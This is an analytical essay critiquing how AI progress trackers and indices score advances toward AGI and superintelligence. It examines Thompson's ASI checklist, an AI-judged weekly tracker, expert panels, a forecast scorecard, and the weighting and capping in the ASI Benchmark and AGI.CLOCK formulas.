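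The decision was sound, and few mathematicians, if any, would consider the result minor. But the list sets no threshold for "major", so if the model had solved a respected but less famous problem, no outsider could have predicted which colour the item would get.

#6 shows what happens when no result of that kind settles the matter. Its full wording is "First new discovery (i.e. a new theoretical concept)", and all 49 entries are orange. They include a calculation in particle physics that nobody had managed before and a German Enigma message from 1941 that had resisted codebreakers until GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke it. Elsewhere on the same page Thompson has a table headed "2025 discoveries", with 32 results from that year. He is evidently happy to call them discoveries, so it is puzzling that the *first* discovery is still only partly achieved.

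The words in brackets may explain this, since a decoded message is new knowledge but not a new theoretical concept. If Thompson reads the item that strictly, though, most of the 49 entries are poor evidence for it, because breaking more ciphers would never amount to a new concept.

Some entries come closer. In December 2025 the physicist Stephen Hsu reported that GPT-5 had come up with the main idea of a paper he had published and derived its core equations. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain computing problems must take. Researchers had relied on it in hundreds of papers. The same announcement included an existence proof for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together. Thompson tagged the announcement to #6 and left it orange. Perhaps he doesn't count a refuted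 hypothesis or an existence proof as a new concept, which would be fair, but he gives no reason and doesn't say what would turn the item green.

Item #6 begins with "first", so it needs only one qualifying event, and 49 events that each fall short don't satisfy it. If any entry in the log qualifies, #6 should be green. Otherwise, it requires something that Thompson has yet to describe.

### What orange means

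The widest use of orange came from a government order. On 24 November 2025, the US president launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme. As Thompson (2025) quotes it in *Genesis Mission datasets*, the order calls for an AI platform that would use federal scientific data to train scientific models and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

Thompson labelled his entry on the order "INFO only" but gave it 20 orange tags, more than any other entry in the log. He linked six of the tagged items (#1, #9, #14, #17, #18 and #33) to the order's stated targets, such as biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The other 14 include #27, the end of traditional economics, and #46, a terraformed planet.

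He gives his reasons for most of these tags in *A Comprehensive Analysis of US Science Datasets* (Thompson, 2026), where he estimates which data the national laboratories will contribute and matches them to the list. For #27, he argues that data on materials will let people make rare resources out of waste, so that physical goods lose their minimum price. For #46 and #47, he cites two sets of simulations as a foundation for managing the atmospheres and magnetic fields of other planets. He describes one as modeling how structures form in the universe and the other as an archive of Earth's climate. Changing the atmosphere of Mars would require good climate models, but it would also require much else, none of which the order provides.

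The analysis also covers 20 items, but it includes #32, international governance by AI, where the log has #33, a million humanoid robots at work. The difference doesn't affect any status, because both items have other entries.

In August 2026 a viewer pointed out that an animation on the site showed the Genesis items as partially achieved while the official grid of statuses did not. Thompson then added nine items to the grid but did not name them. Going by the dates in the log, Genesis was the only evidence for 11 items at that time, so two of them may already have been orange on the grid.

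Thompson defined orange when the correction was made, 21 months after he published the list. It means "documented material progress toward an indicator", which includes funded programmes, research infrastructure, formal missions and other work that might enable the result. In the Genesis entry, he now adds that orange does not mean an item is complete or close to complete.

That is a very low bar, and several items have only just cleared it. In each row of this table, the evidence is everything in the log for that item:

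| Item | What it requires | Evidence for orange |
|---|---|---|
| #13 | Most mental disorders resolved | An AI system that updates reviews of medical research |
| #15 | 100 million surgeries by AI with no human help | One operation on a mouse, with a vet approving each irreversible step |
| #24 | A region with basic income for all | Thompson's own submission to a South Australian inquiry |
| #32 | Integrated international governance by AI | A study in which GPT-5 followed the law more often than US judges |
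| #46 | A terraformed planet | The Genesis Mission order |

Seven more items (#3, #16, #17, #19, #27, #37 and #45) depend on Genesis alone. Without Genesis and Thompson's submission, the number of orange items would fall from 36 to 27. The submission is an especially weak basis for a status because Thompson, who keeps the score, moved an item by recommending it.

A low bar for orange has some merit. The list has only one step between nothing and completion, so everything from a signed order to a nearly finished project has to share that colour. If the list is meant to catch early signs, a funded programme backed by national laboratories and leading AI companies is worth noticing. Thompson also tells readers who reach the Genesis entry that orange does not imply closeness to the goal.

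Most people would take the grid's label "partially achieved" to mean that part of the thing exists. No one has terraformed any part of a planet, and a document that recommends extraordinary living standards has not given any region a basic income. "Work under way" would describe these items better.

A low bar for orange also makes the colour less informative over time, because an item stays orange until someone completes it. Item #33, which requires a million robots at work, has been eligible for orange since the Genesis order, so the Chinese robot registrations and the Tesla production line that Thompson logged in 2026 could not change its colour.

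Thompson also doesn't apply the definition everywhere it would fit. Companies that build household robots are doing as much enabling work for #35, a billion robots in homes, as for #34, a million, but #34 is orange and #35 has no tag. Items #43 and #44, which concern users of brain-machine interfaces, differ in the same way. If climate simulations are progress toward terraforming one planet, they would seem to be some progress toward #48, the use of all the planets. Thompson's restraint with these harder items is probably wise, but the definition doesn't explain it. Someone else who applied the definition strictly could turn most of the 12 untagged items orange.

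### The end of mathematics tracking

In the entry where he turned #4 and #5 green, Thompson also said he would no longer record mathematical achievements and referred readers to another site, VibeMathed. He explained why in August, writing of mathematics in *The Memo* that "I consider it to be a solved problem" (Thompson, 2026).

Leaving out later proofs doesn't affect the score, because both items record a first, which can happen only once. It also keeps the log readable, since OpenAI alone had published more than 700 AI proofs by October 2026.

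It matters more to anyone who uses the log to see how fast AI is improving. Up to May 2026, 21 entries cited #4 or #5, and since then none has. If a reader plotted these entries by month, progress in mathematics would appear to stop just when it was speeding up. In August, for example, a Claude model raised the proven minimum share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that lie where the Riemann hypothesis places them from 41.6% to 67.2%. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Thompson reported the result in the newsletter, but the log has no entry for it.

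Thompson listed some later mathematics under other headings, with a note explaining each exception. In August he logged ten OpenAI proofs because the model had also translated them into a form that a computer can check, and because all ten solutions would have cost only about $2,000. In September he added a counterexample to a 1967 conjecture about plasmas because of its relevance to fusion energy. He listed OpenAI's October announcement for its computer science and physics. Whether a proof gets onto the list now depends on whether Thompson sees a use for it outside mathematics, so he must again judge relevance.

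Thompson had already narrowed the log once. In January 2026, while #5 was still orange, he stopped tracking AI solutions to Erdős problems and sent readers to a list kept by the mathematician Terence Tao. Four months later, a result on an Erdős problem completed the item. Thompson rightly made an exception for it, but it is risky to exclude a type of result that could still complete an open item.

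### Dates, links and corrections

Readers can criticize all these decisions largely because Thompson publishes them. Every entry has a date, and nearly all have links, often to a paper as well as an announcement. A reader who thinks that Genesis should not count, or that #6 should be green, can find the relevant entries and work out a different total, which would not be possible from a percentage alone.

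He also corrects himself in public. Besides changing the grid in August, he marked a supposedly new Maya site as withdrawn after learning that archaeologists had already mapped it, and he noted a newspaper's correction to its story about the start-up Medvi. He also updates entries when the evidence gets stronger. A month after he logged the nearer of the two planet candidates, he noted that NASA's team had added it to their official list.

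The items in *Alan's ASI checklist (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024) have the same wording in November 2026 as they did in April 2026, and Thompson links to an archived copy from the month he published the list. He did not make #4 and #5 easier by rewriting them shortly before they turned green.

Some edits to the log are harder to see. The entry about a cancer vaccine for a dog credited one technology executive in the April version and now credits another, and Thompson left no note of the change. The Genesis entry, dated November 2025, now explains orange near the top, but that explanation was missing in April. A new reader would naturally assume that Thompson had defined "partial" before he assigned the 20 tags.

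## Scoring by written rules, panels and AI judges

Changes to Thompson's list depend on Thompson's judgment, so predicting the next one means predicting what Thompson will decide. Other projects give the scorer less freedom. In one, an AI model makes the weekly decision using written rules, and another asks a panel of experts. A third, Edison's *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), grades a well-known AI forecast and states in advance what would change some of the grades.

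### A weekly script with an AI judge

Every Monday a script collects the week's science, health and policy news for the *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* and passes it to an AI model, which compares the stories with a short set of rules. Ordinary code then enforces the numerical limits, and a public log records every change with its source. The AI Progress Tracker gives these rules:

- A score can rise only if AI played a "direct, named part" in the advance. The proof must be peer-reviewed work, a regulator's decision, official data or something already in use.
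- A score can fall on the same kinds of proof, such as a worsening official statistic or a policy reversal, whether or not AI was involved.
- Announcements, funding rounds, animal studies, opinion pieces and predictions never count.
- A score can change by at most 3 points, once a week, and each article counts only once.

Under these rules, neither the Genesis Mission order nor the mouse operation that Thompson counts toward 100 million autonomous surgeries could have raised a score. The rules cause some delay, because a promising drug does not change the score until a journal or regulator has acted. The delay does little harm here, since the outcomes on this list, such as a 95% fall in cancer deaths, would come even later.

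The code can check only some of the rules. It can reject a rise of 5 points or a link that has already counted, but the AI model has to judge whether AI really contributed to a discovery or a press office mentioned it for publicity. The model also chooses between 1, 2 and 3 points without written criteria for each. The requirement that AI play a named part may also become harder to apply. Few researchers name the spreadsheet they used, and they may stop naming AI if it becomes equally routine.

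The model also judges relevance. For the prediction that a coalition of democracies will gain a clear advantage in AI, the page links a story about a mass firing that MIT Technology Review described as another blow to American science. Weaker science may eventually reduce the United States' lead in AI, but the connection is about as loose as some in Thompson's log. For the prediction of a free information environment, the page links a UN News report on murdered journalists. The report, also carried by allAfrica (2026), found that 86% of journalist killings went unpunished in 2024–2025, one percentage point more than in the previous two years. This figure is a reasonable sign of how free the press is, but it doesn't measure anything about AI.

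### Two points for measles

On 30 November 2026 the score for preventing and treating nearly all natural infectious disease fell from 33 to 31 because, according to the tracker's note, the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status that month. PBS News' *U.S. and Mexico officially lose measles-elimination status* (2026) attributes the American outbreak largely to spread among unvaccinated people. The score fell because too few people had taken a vaccine that has existed for decades, even though no AI system had become less capable.

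The article behind the cut also reported that measles deaths are at a record low (Global Issues, *Measles deaths hit historic low, but US, Mexico and Bolivia lose elimination status*, 2026, a reprint of the UN News story that the tracker links). WHO's *Historic low in measles deaths, but immunization gaps threaten progress* (2026) estimates that 72,000 people died of measles in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2000, and credits wider vaccination. The fall in deaths could not raise the score because AI had no named part in it, but the three countries' loss of elimination status could lower it.

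Over time, this difference between rises and falls would lower the scores. Suppose a health statistic worsens one year, which lowers the score by 2 points, and recovers fully the next year without AI. After five such cycles, the score would be 10 points lower even though the statistic would be back where it started.

The tracker describes a score as a judgment of how far the world has moved toward a prediction, but its rules mix that aim with measuring what AI has contributed. A score falls when the world gets worse, but rises only when AI helps make it better. Under the tracker's description, a drop in measles deaths should count whatever caused it. If the score were meant to measure AI's contribution, vaccine refusal should not affect it.

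### What the three-point limit implies

Lifespan extension stands at 10, so it would need at least

$$\frac{100 - 10}{3} = 30$$

weekly changes to reach 100. If the first came on Monday 7 December 2026, the last could come no earlier than 28 June 2027, whatever happened in medicine. Economic growth, at 5, would need 32 changes, so the headline score cannot reach 100% before 12 July 2027.

Few of these predictions could come true that quickly anyway. The cap on each change also reduces the damage if the AI model misreads a story, which matters because the page mentions no human approval before a change takes effect.

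The cap has a worse effect on large advances. If a regulator approved an AI-designed drug that completely prevented Alzheimer's disease, the score for that item would rise from 15 to 18. A much weaker drug could earn the same 3 points. Any further rise would depend partly on how many more qualifying articles appeared. The rules prevent an article from counting twice, but different articles about the same event can each count. PBS News reported the American and Mexican loss of status ten days before the UN News story, and under the published rules each article could have lowered the score in a different week.

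### Where the starting scores came from

The rules govern changes to scores, but the page doesn't explain how its maker set the initial scores. Fifteen of the 18 scores are multiples of five and have no linked story. The other three, 31, 23 and 14, have linked stories, all of which report setbacks.

If those three started at 35, 25 and 15, the average was originally 18.3% and is now 17.9%, both of which round to the 18% headline. Almost all of the headline figure would then come from the starting scores rather than the weekly procedure. It is hard to see, for example, why lifespan extension deserves a 10, since a scorer who considered only life expectancy might have started it near zero.

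### Who checks the AI judge

An AI model can apply the same instructions every week and has no financial interest in the scores, but it may still have blind spots or favour certain kinds of story. The page doesn't name the model, though readers would reasonably want to know whether an Anthropic model is grading predictions made by the head of Anthropic. According to the page, the tracker has no affiliation with the company. Its maker has little obvious to gain beyond attention, and has published the code, so someone else could run the same news through a different model and compare the results.

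The *AI 2027 Tracker* follows 53 predictions from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence. AI agents gather evidence each week and draft updates, but the tracker's maker approves every change of status. Each prediction's page shows the evidence for and against it and what would change the verdict.

A human reviewer can catch a story that an AI agent has misunderstood, but may not notice one that the agents failed to find. The tracker's reviewer, who works on "AI transformation" in Hamburg, also hopes it will create urgency about safety. That aim is respectable, but it gives the reviewer a reason to prefer alarming statuses when approving them.

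### Experts who answer separately

Caruso begins the case for the Singularity Index by arguing that leaders of AI companies are badly placed to say when superintelligence will arrive, because they can profit when investors believe the date. For example, Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, said in 2024 that superintelligence was about ten years away, and by mid-2026 he said it was about two years away. Over the same period, SoftBank circulated a pitch deck that used superintelligence to justify its valuation. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied the definition of AGI to profit. The companies narrowed that definition in late 2025 and deleted it in April 2026. Elon Musk kept roughly the same definition of AGI but moved his predicted date from 2025 to 2026 while his company xAI was raising billions.

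All of these people clearly have a stake in what others believe, but it is harder to establish whether that distorts their dates, and in which direction. Son said the first estimate was deliberately long, so anyone who had added a few years to correct for hype would have made it worse. Forecasters without a company to promote also change their minds. Edison notes that the median expert forecast for AGI moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. Caruso's examples are a good reason to want an independent estimate, but they don't show that the companies' dates are wrong.

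For the expert part of the Index, respondents each complete a questionnaire alone, because people in a live discussion tend to move toward the first estimate they hear. The publisher, Q16 PBC, does not release individual answers. It updates the Index only after a complete round, so a week of dramatic news does not change it.

Five subjects count toward the score: reasoning (which has the most weight), the trajectory of capabilities, autonomy, AI's ability to improve itself, and computing infrastructure. Governance and international competition appear only as context. The score is supposed to be the share of the distance to superintelligence already covered, but the trajectory concerns speed, and infrastructure is an input. If progress slowed, the trajectory part might fall and lower the score even though no AI system had lost an ability.

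Caruso gives no formula for combining the experts' answers with the signals of what AI systems can do. If the signals pointed to 0.6 and the median expert said 0.3, the Index would be 0.45 with equal weights, but 0.36 if the experts counted for 80%. Converting a test result into a share of the distance to superintelligence also requires judgment, because the endpoint has no precise definition.

Ten respondents, the minimum for publication, is also a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random from all qualified experts, there would be only about an 89% chance that the median answer among all those experts lay between the third-lowest and third-highest of the ten answers. If those two answers were 0.3 and 0.6, a rise in the Index from 0.45 to 0.50 could easily come from a change in who replied.

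The experts won't be a random sample. Q16 PBC asks for volunteers and opens its appeal by addressing people interested in AI safety and what may happen once superintelligence arrives. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a confused idea is unlikely to apply. Caruso acknowledges the problem and says the selection of experts is the part most in need of criticism.

Under Q16, panelists should not be employees of the companies it assesses. This avoids an obvious conflict of interest but excludes some people who have used unreleased models. Shareholders and former employees could still take part. Other volunteers, called scouts, collect papers and incidents between rounds and add a line on why each matters. Panelists answer separately, but if they rely on this collection, they may all miss what it omits.

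Mistakes can also enter when writers turn the panel's answers into a published assessment. *Introducing LEAP*, an announcement of another expert panel on AI, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. A commenter who checked the underlying report argued that the announcement had seriously misreported the answers to that question.

Q16 has its own financial interest, a paid tier, which Caruso says gives it a reason to be accurate rather than to favour any particular date. That is plausible, but a subscription also sells better if superintelligence seems close enough to check on every quarter. An Index that stayed at the same value for three years might attract few subscribers even if it were accurate.

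The public reading is probably still provisional, since Q16 does not appear to have published a result from its October round by early December. Caruso does not say whether the preliminary reading met the ten-person minimum.

### Verdicts with conditions attached

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Edison graded eight of its predictions two years later and set out what would change the verdicts:

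| Prediction | Verdict in June 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates by 2025/26 | On track | Wrong if AI still can't do most representative entry-level tasks without human cleanup by the end of 2026 |
| Computing power and algorithms together improve about tenfold a year | On track | Wrong if the next generation is more than a factor of ten below trend, or a major lab publicly abandons scaling |
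| Investment accelerates toward a trillion dollars | On track | None stated |
| Open-source AI fades | Wrong | Open if it falls more than about 18 months behind for two generations, or if it depends largely on copying that companies manage to block |
| AGI by 2027 | Open | Wrong if no system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028 |
| US government AGI project by 2027/28 | Open | None stated |
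| Intelligence explosion in 2027–29 | Pending | None stated |
| Superintelligence and decisive advantage in the 2030s | Pending | None stated |

Edison promises conditions for every verdict but states them for only four. The government project at least has a deadline.

The condition on scaling is the most precise. At a growth rate of ten times a year, falling a factor of ten below the trend means being about a year late. Outsiders could roughly check this if they knew how much computing power a model had used. The alternative condition is weaker because it depends on what a company chooses to announce, and Caruso's examples give reason to be cautious about such announcements.

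The deadline for the condition on college graduates is the end of December 2026. Edison's verdict of "on track" relies on test results, including a score of about 83% on a knowledge-work benchmark, but the condition for "wrong" concerns whether AI can replace a junior colleague. The scorecard doesn't define which tasks are representative or how much correction counts as cleanup, so two people could assess the same AI in January 2027 and reach opposite verdicts. It also has no grade for a prediction that has come true, since the highest grade is "on track".

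For AGI, Edison has not yet defined "meaningful fraction", but asks readers for suggestions and promises to define it before the deadline. That is better than defining it afterwards, but a definition written in late 2027, when most of the evidence is already available, would not constrain the scorer much.

The "wrong" verdict on open-source AI depends on how one reads the essay. Edison puts the best open models three to six months behind the leading ones, a gap too small to count as fading. A commenter replied that open models were much further behind and that heavy investment showed the leading companies still had an advantage. Edison granted that the leaders could keep a lasting advantage even if open models didn't fade, so only the first half of the prediction, that open models would fade, might be wrong. Hours before publishing the scorecard, Edison asked in the comments on Harris's *How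 did Leopold do?* (2026), an earlier evaluation of the essay, whether "wrong" was too strong, but the published summary calls it the one prediction that is "clearly wrong".

Edison first had to choose which forecasts to grade. Edison left out the essay's forecast of AI revenue, which was behind schedule, and described this as declining to count it as a win. The omission also kept a poor result out of the tally of three "on track" and one "wrong". Another scorer could have chosen a quite different set, since the AI Prophecy Index (2025) tracks 22 of Aschenbrenner's forecasts. Edison admits that concrete predictions are easier to grade and that the important strategic ones may be left out as a result.

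Edison discloses running a website for the scorecard. Anthropic's Claude helped gather the evidence for every verdict, and that evidence includes a strong coding score by a Claude model. Edison reviewed the sources and takes responsibility for the grades, but Claude still influenced which facts Edison considered.

Forecasters who grade themselves have an even stronger motive to be lenient. The State of AI Report nevertheless lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 of its own forecasts. Its success rate is 48%, or 57% counting each partial hit as half. The AI Futures Project reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its forecasters had expected a score of 85% on a programming benchmark by mid-2025, and that the best result was 74.5%. Because the forecast gave a figure and a date, they had little room to call it a success.

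## How item scores are combined into one number

Thompson's headline score of 2/50 is 4%. Counting each of his 36 partially achieved indicators as half a point would raise the score to 40%, and counting each as a quarter point would raise it to 22%.

Most trackers that publish a percentage use some version of a weighted mean:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, $s_i$ is the score of item $i$ on a scale from 0 to 100, and $w_i$ is its weight. The checklist's maker has to decide how many points each status earns, how much each item weighs, and whether to cap an item's score at some level. Averaging also lets a high score in one area offset a low score in another.

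Equal weights are common. The *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* weights its 18 predictions equally, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) does the same with ten domains of human ability. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* is an exception, because Alan Thompson assigns percentages to individual news events without a formula.

### Working out the ASI Benchmark's points

The makers of the ASI Benchmark publish neither a formula for their domain percentages nor an overall figure. A reader can still work out the points for each status from those percentages. In December 2025, domain I (core cognitive abilities) had four achieved items, one item in progress and a score of 94%. If an achieved item earns 100 points and all items in a domain weigh the same, the points $p$ for an item in progress must satisfy

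$$\frac{4 \times 100 + p}{5} = 94, \quad \text{so } p = 70$$

Domain II (agents and autonomy) had five items in progress, one emerging item and a score of 65%. That gives the points $e$ for an emerging item:

$$\frac{5 \times 70 + e}{6} = 65, \quad \text{so } e = 40$$

Domain X (alignment and safety) had one item in progress, two emerging and two distant, with a score of 34%. The points $d$ for a distant item follow:

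$$\frac{70 + 2 \times 40 + 2d}{5} = 34, \quad \text{so } d = 10$$

This calculation did not use Domain IX (the physical world), so that domain is a good check on the result. It had one achieved item, three emerging and one distant, which should give (100 + 120 + 10) / 5 = 46%, matching the published figure. The same point values also reproduce the other six domains' scores without rounding.

Across the whole list, 13 items were achieved, 21 in progress, 14 emerging and 3 distant. The overall mean is therefore

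$$\frac{13 \times 100 + 21 \times 70 + 14 \times 40 + 3 \times 10}{51} = \frac{3360}{51} \approx 65.9\%$$

Averaging the ten domain percentages also gives 65.9%. The statuses date from June 2025, and the newest work in the ASI Benchmark bibliography is from 2023, so the figure is old. If ten items have since moved up one status, the mean should be almost six points higher.

### Other points for the same statuses

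Achieved items supply only 25.5 of those 65.9 points. Items in progress supply 28.8, emerging items 11.0 and distant items 0.6, so most of the score comes from things that no AI can yet do reliably. The total depends heavily on how generously the makers reward unfinished work:

| Achieved | In progress | Emerging | Distant | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 40 | 10 | 65.9% |
| 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 | 62.1% |
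| 100 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 52.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25.5% |

The statuses are the same in every row, and none of the rows is obviously right. The makers define an item in progress as one with "functional prototypes". For such an item, 70 points may be fair if it is software that needs only a little more testing, but seems generous if it is a robot that has to work around people.

The 10 points for a distant item are harder to defend. The makers define "distant" as "little to no substantial progress", with fundamental obstacles remaining. Yet a list with all 51 items rated distant would score 10%, which is the lowest possible score. The second row of the table gives distant items zero points and keeps the steps between ratings equal, which lowers the total by nearly four points.

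The equal steps between statuses are also an assumption. An item gains 30 points each time it moves up a status, from distant to emerging to in progress to achieved. But the status definitions only establish an order. They don't imply that going from no progress to a limited proof of concept is as big an advance as going from a prototype to something robust and widely demonstrated.

Statisticians who rank countries also have to combine many measures into one number. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers ways to do this. It lists grades such as "partly achieved" as one way to put different measures on a common scale, but warns that categories discard a lot of information about differences in the original data. It also says a weighted sum is generally meaningful only if the measures share a scale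 on which a step of a given size always means the same thing, as a degree does on a thermometer. The ASI Benchmark's statuses have no steps of fixed size until someone assigns points to them.

### A cap at expert level

Test results avoid the need for statuses. AGI.CLOCK is a web page that follows six public benchmarks. Its makers take the best AI score on each benchmark, $a_i$, and divide it by a threshold for expert humans, $h_i$. They stop at 100%:

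$$s_i = 100 \times \min\left(1, \frac{a_i}{h_i}\right)$$

They then average the six results. On 13 June 2026 the page had these figures, to which the last column adds the ratio without the cap:

| Benchmark | Subject | Best AI | Expert threshold | Ratio without cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 85% | 85% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench | Fixing software bugs | 95% | 92% | 103% |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 47.6% | 5% | 952% |
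| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 94.6% | 69.3% | 137% |
| MMLU-Pro | Professional knowledge | 89.6% | 85% | 105% |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 91.6% | 78% | 117% |

All six scores were at or above the cap, so the index was 100% and the makers announced that AI had reached their threshold for AGI. They call the index a weighted average but don't publish the weights. By June the weights no longer affected the index, since any weighted average of six scores of 100% is 100%.

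The cap keeps one very high ratio from dominating the index. Without it, the plain average of the six ratios would be 252%, almost entirely because of FrontierMath, and the index could have passed 100% while AI was still failing most of the other tests.

FrontierMath's ratio is so large because its threshold is low. Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, reports in *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* that about forty strong mathematics students and specialists tried 23 of the problems in a competition at MIT. They worked in eight teams for four and a half hours. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and between them, the teams solved about 35%. After adjusting for the difficulty of the full benchmark, Epoch AI put the human baseline between 30% and 50%.

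That adjustment may be too generous, because the same method would nearly double the known score of an AI model that took the test. But even half of Epoch's lower figure is three times the Clock's threshold. If the threshold were 50%, the FrontierMath item would score 95%. With equal weights, the index would fall only slightly, to 99.2%, but the makers could no longer say that AI had passed every test.

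What the cap conceals is easiest to see with three imaginary AI systems. Each takes three tests on which experts score 80%:

| System | Test scores | Index with cap | Index without cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 80, 80 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 99, 99, 99 | 100% | 123.8% |
| C | 99, 99, 60 | 91.7% | 107.5% |

Systems A and B have the same capped score, even though A gets one task in five wrong and B gets only one in a hundred wrong. Removing the cap separates them, but it also puts C ahead of A, even though C is well below expert level on one test. The index's designer has to decide which of these flaws is worse. The cap makes sense for a score that measures progress toward human level. A superintelligence index with the same cap would stop at 100% exactly where Thompson's definition of superintelligence begins, and well short of Bostrom's.

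Removing the cap would add only limited room at the top, because no AI can get more than every question right. With an expert threshold of 85%, the highest possible score on MMLU-Pro would be about 118%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out more generally in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. They use a statistical method to link many benchmarks, so that researchers can compare models that no single test could separate.

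The scale also gives unearned credit for random guessing. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four answers per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. Divided by the threshold of 69.3%, that counts as 36% of the way to expert level, which adds six points to an equally weighted index of six tests.

The Clock also gives the best AI score on each test without naming the model. Its data come from LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, and LLM Stats' *FrontierMath* attributes the 47.6% to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Other models may hold the other five records. One model that specializes in mathematics and another that specializes in programming could therefore raise the index together, although neither would be general. The Clock defines AGI as passing all the thresholds simultaneously, so a fair test would need all six scores from one system.

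### Strengths that offset weaknesses

The OECD handbook illustrates offsetting with two imaginary countries and four measures. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on everything. Both have an average of 6, although life in them would be very different. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, separates them:

$$\sqrt[4]{21 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1} \approx 2.14 \qquad \sqrt[4]{6 \times 6 \times 6 \times 6} = 6$$

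A one-point gain also raises the geometric mean more when it comes on a weak measure. It raises the uneven country's mean by 19%, while a one-point gain on any measure raises the even country's by 4%.

Offsetting matters a lot for the ASI Benchmark, whose makers want a superintelligence to be safe as well as capable. Suppose an AI achieved every item in nine domains, but all five items in the tenth, alignment and safety, remained "distant". The ordinary mean would be 91%, which suggests near-complete success even though nobody would know how to control this extremely capable system. The geometric mean of the ten domain scores would be 79%, which is lower but still looks reassuring, partly because "distant" items earn 10 points. If they earned nothing, the geometric mean would be zero.

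The choice of mean makes little difference for the December 2025 domain scores because none was close to zero. Their geometric mean is 63.7%, and their arithmetic mean is 65.9%.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) shows how a zero in one domain affects different kinds of average, using the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Its ordinary mean was 58%, its geometric mean 16%, and its harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more, 0%. Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another, so skill at mathematics can't make up for an inability to remember. He proposes averaging the results from the whole range of means between the ordinary and the harmonic, which gives GPT-5 24%.

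The argument is reasonable, but the geometric mean is sensitive to how a zero score is handled. It is zero if any score is zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing the zero with one millionth, and using one hundredth instead would give about 39%. He supports the 24% by noting that it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18% depending on the version. Agreement with one hard test is weak evidence, because an easier test would have agreed better with the ordinary mean.

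How heavily weak abilities should lower the combined score depends on what the score is for. The ordinary mean may be enough for estimating how many kinds of office work an AI could take over, since a firm can use the AI for what it does well and leave the rest to people. If the question is whether the AI could replace a person entirely, its weakest ability should count for much more.

### Weights and how to test them

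The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", including equal weights, which can hide the lack of any evidence for the choice. Equal weights also favour subjects with several items, such as brain-machine interfaces on Thompson's list. Two of the Clock's six benchmarks concern programming, so equal weights would make programming a third of the index.

Overlap between tests can also change which model ranks first. *BenchScope* (2026) examines a ranking of 4,576 language models on six benchmarks, two of which gave almost the same information. When the researchers removed one of the pair, the leading model dropped to fourth place. They then tried 10,000 random sets of weights, and a different model came first in 38% of them. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

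Weights don't always matter this much. *StoreBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents run a simulated online shop, combines scores for business results, reliability and continuity. The top four models and the bottom one keep the same ranks under three different sets of weights. The top model's score, however, is 0.70 with the standard weights, 0.75 when reliability counts for more, and 0.61 when only business results count. A stable ranking is enough for someone choosing a model, but it is little help to a tracker, which usually scores AI as a whole and so has only a single score to report.

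The handbook recommends a sensitivity test, in which the maker recalculates an index under other reasonable choices and publishes the spread of results. In its example, an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, South Korea ranks fifth with a weighted sum and sixteenth with a geometric mean, with the same data and equal weights in both cases. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) applies this kind of test to its own scores, using five linear and two non-linear ways to put its measures on a common scale, and several methods that use only ranks.

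Neither the ASI Benchmark nor the Clock comes with such a test, though both would be easy to check. For the ASI Benchmark, changing the type of mean moves the total by about two points, while changing the value assigned to each status moves it by as much as forty. Publishing and explaining those values would therefore help readers most. According to the handbook, there is no objective method for choosing weights, but an index is still defensible as long as the whole process is open to inspection.

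### Two thirds of the points

A score of 66% on the ASI Benchmark means that AI has earned about two thirds of the available points, under one set of values for the statuses, but not necessarily that it has overcome two thirds of the difficulty. Of the 34.1 points missing, 12.4 would come from completing the items in progress, 16.5 from the emerging items and only 5.3 from the three distant items. The distant items include long-term planning in line with human values, which could easily be harder than everything else on the list combined. AI could reach 94.7% by completing the other 48 items, without any progress on these three.

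Difficulty can also be uneven within a single item. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, who spent about five years at Tesla, said that in his experience each further "nine" of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) takes as much work as the first 90%. By this rule of thumb, a prototype that works 90% of the time represents a fifth of the work on a task that requires 99.999% reliability, but the ASI Benchmark would give it 70 points out of 100.

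A percentage doesn't show how fast AI is progressing, so the remaining third could take much more or much less time than the first two. Ho and colleagues observe that models improve so fast that they spend very little time in the middle of a benchmark's range. In late 2025, Fourati reported that the best version of GPT-5 scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which was 21% of the Clock's expert threshold. By June 2026 the best AI score had reached the threshold, so AI covered the remaining four fifths in less than a year.

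## How far two scores of the same AI models can differ

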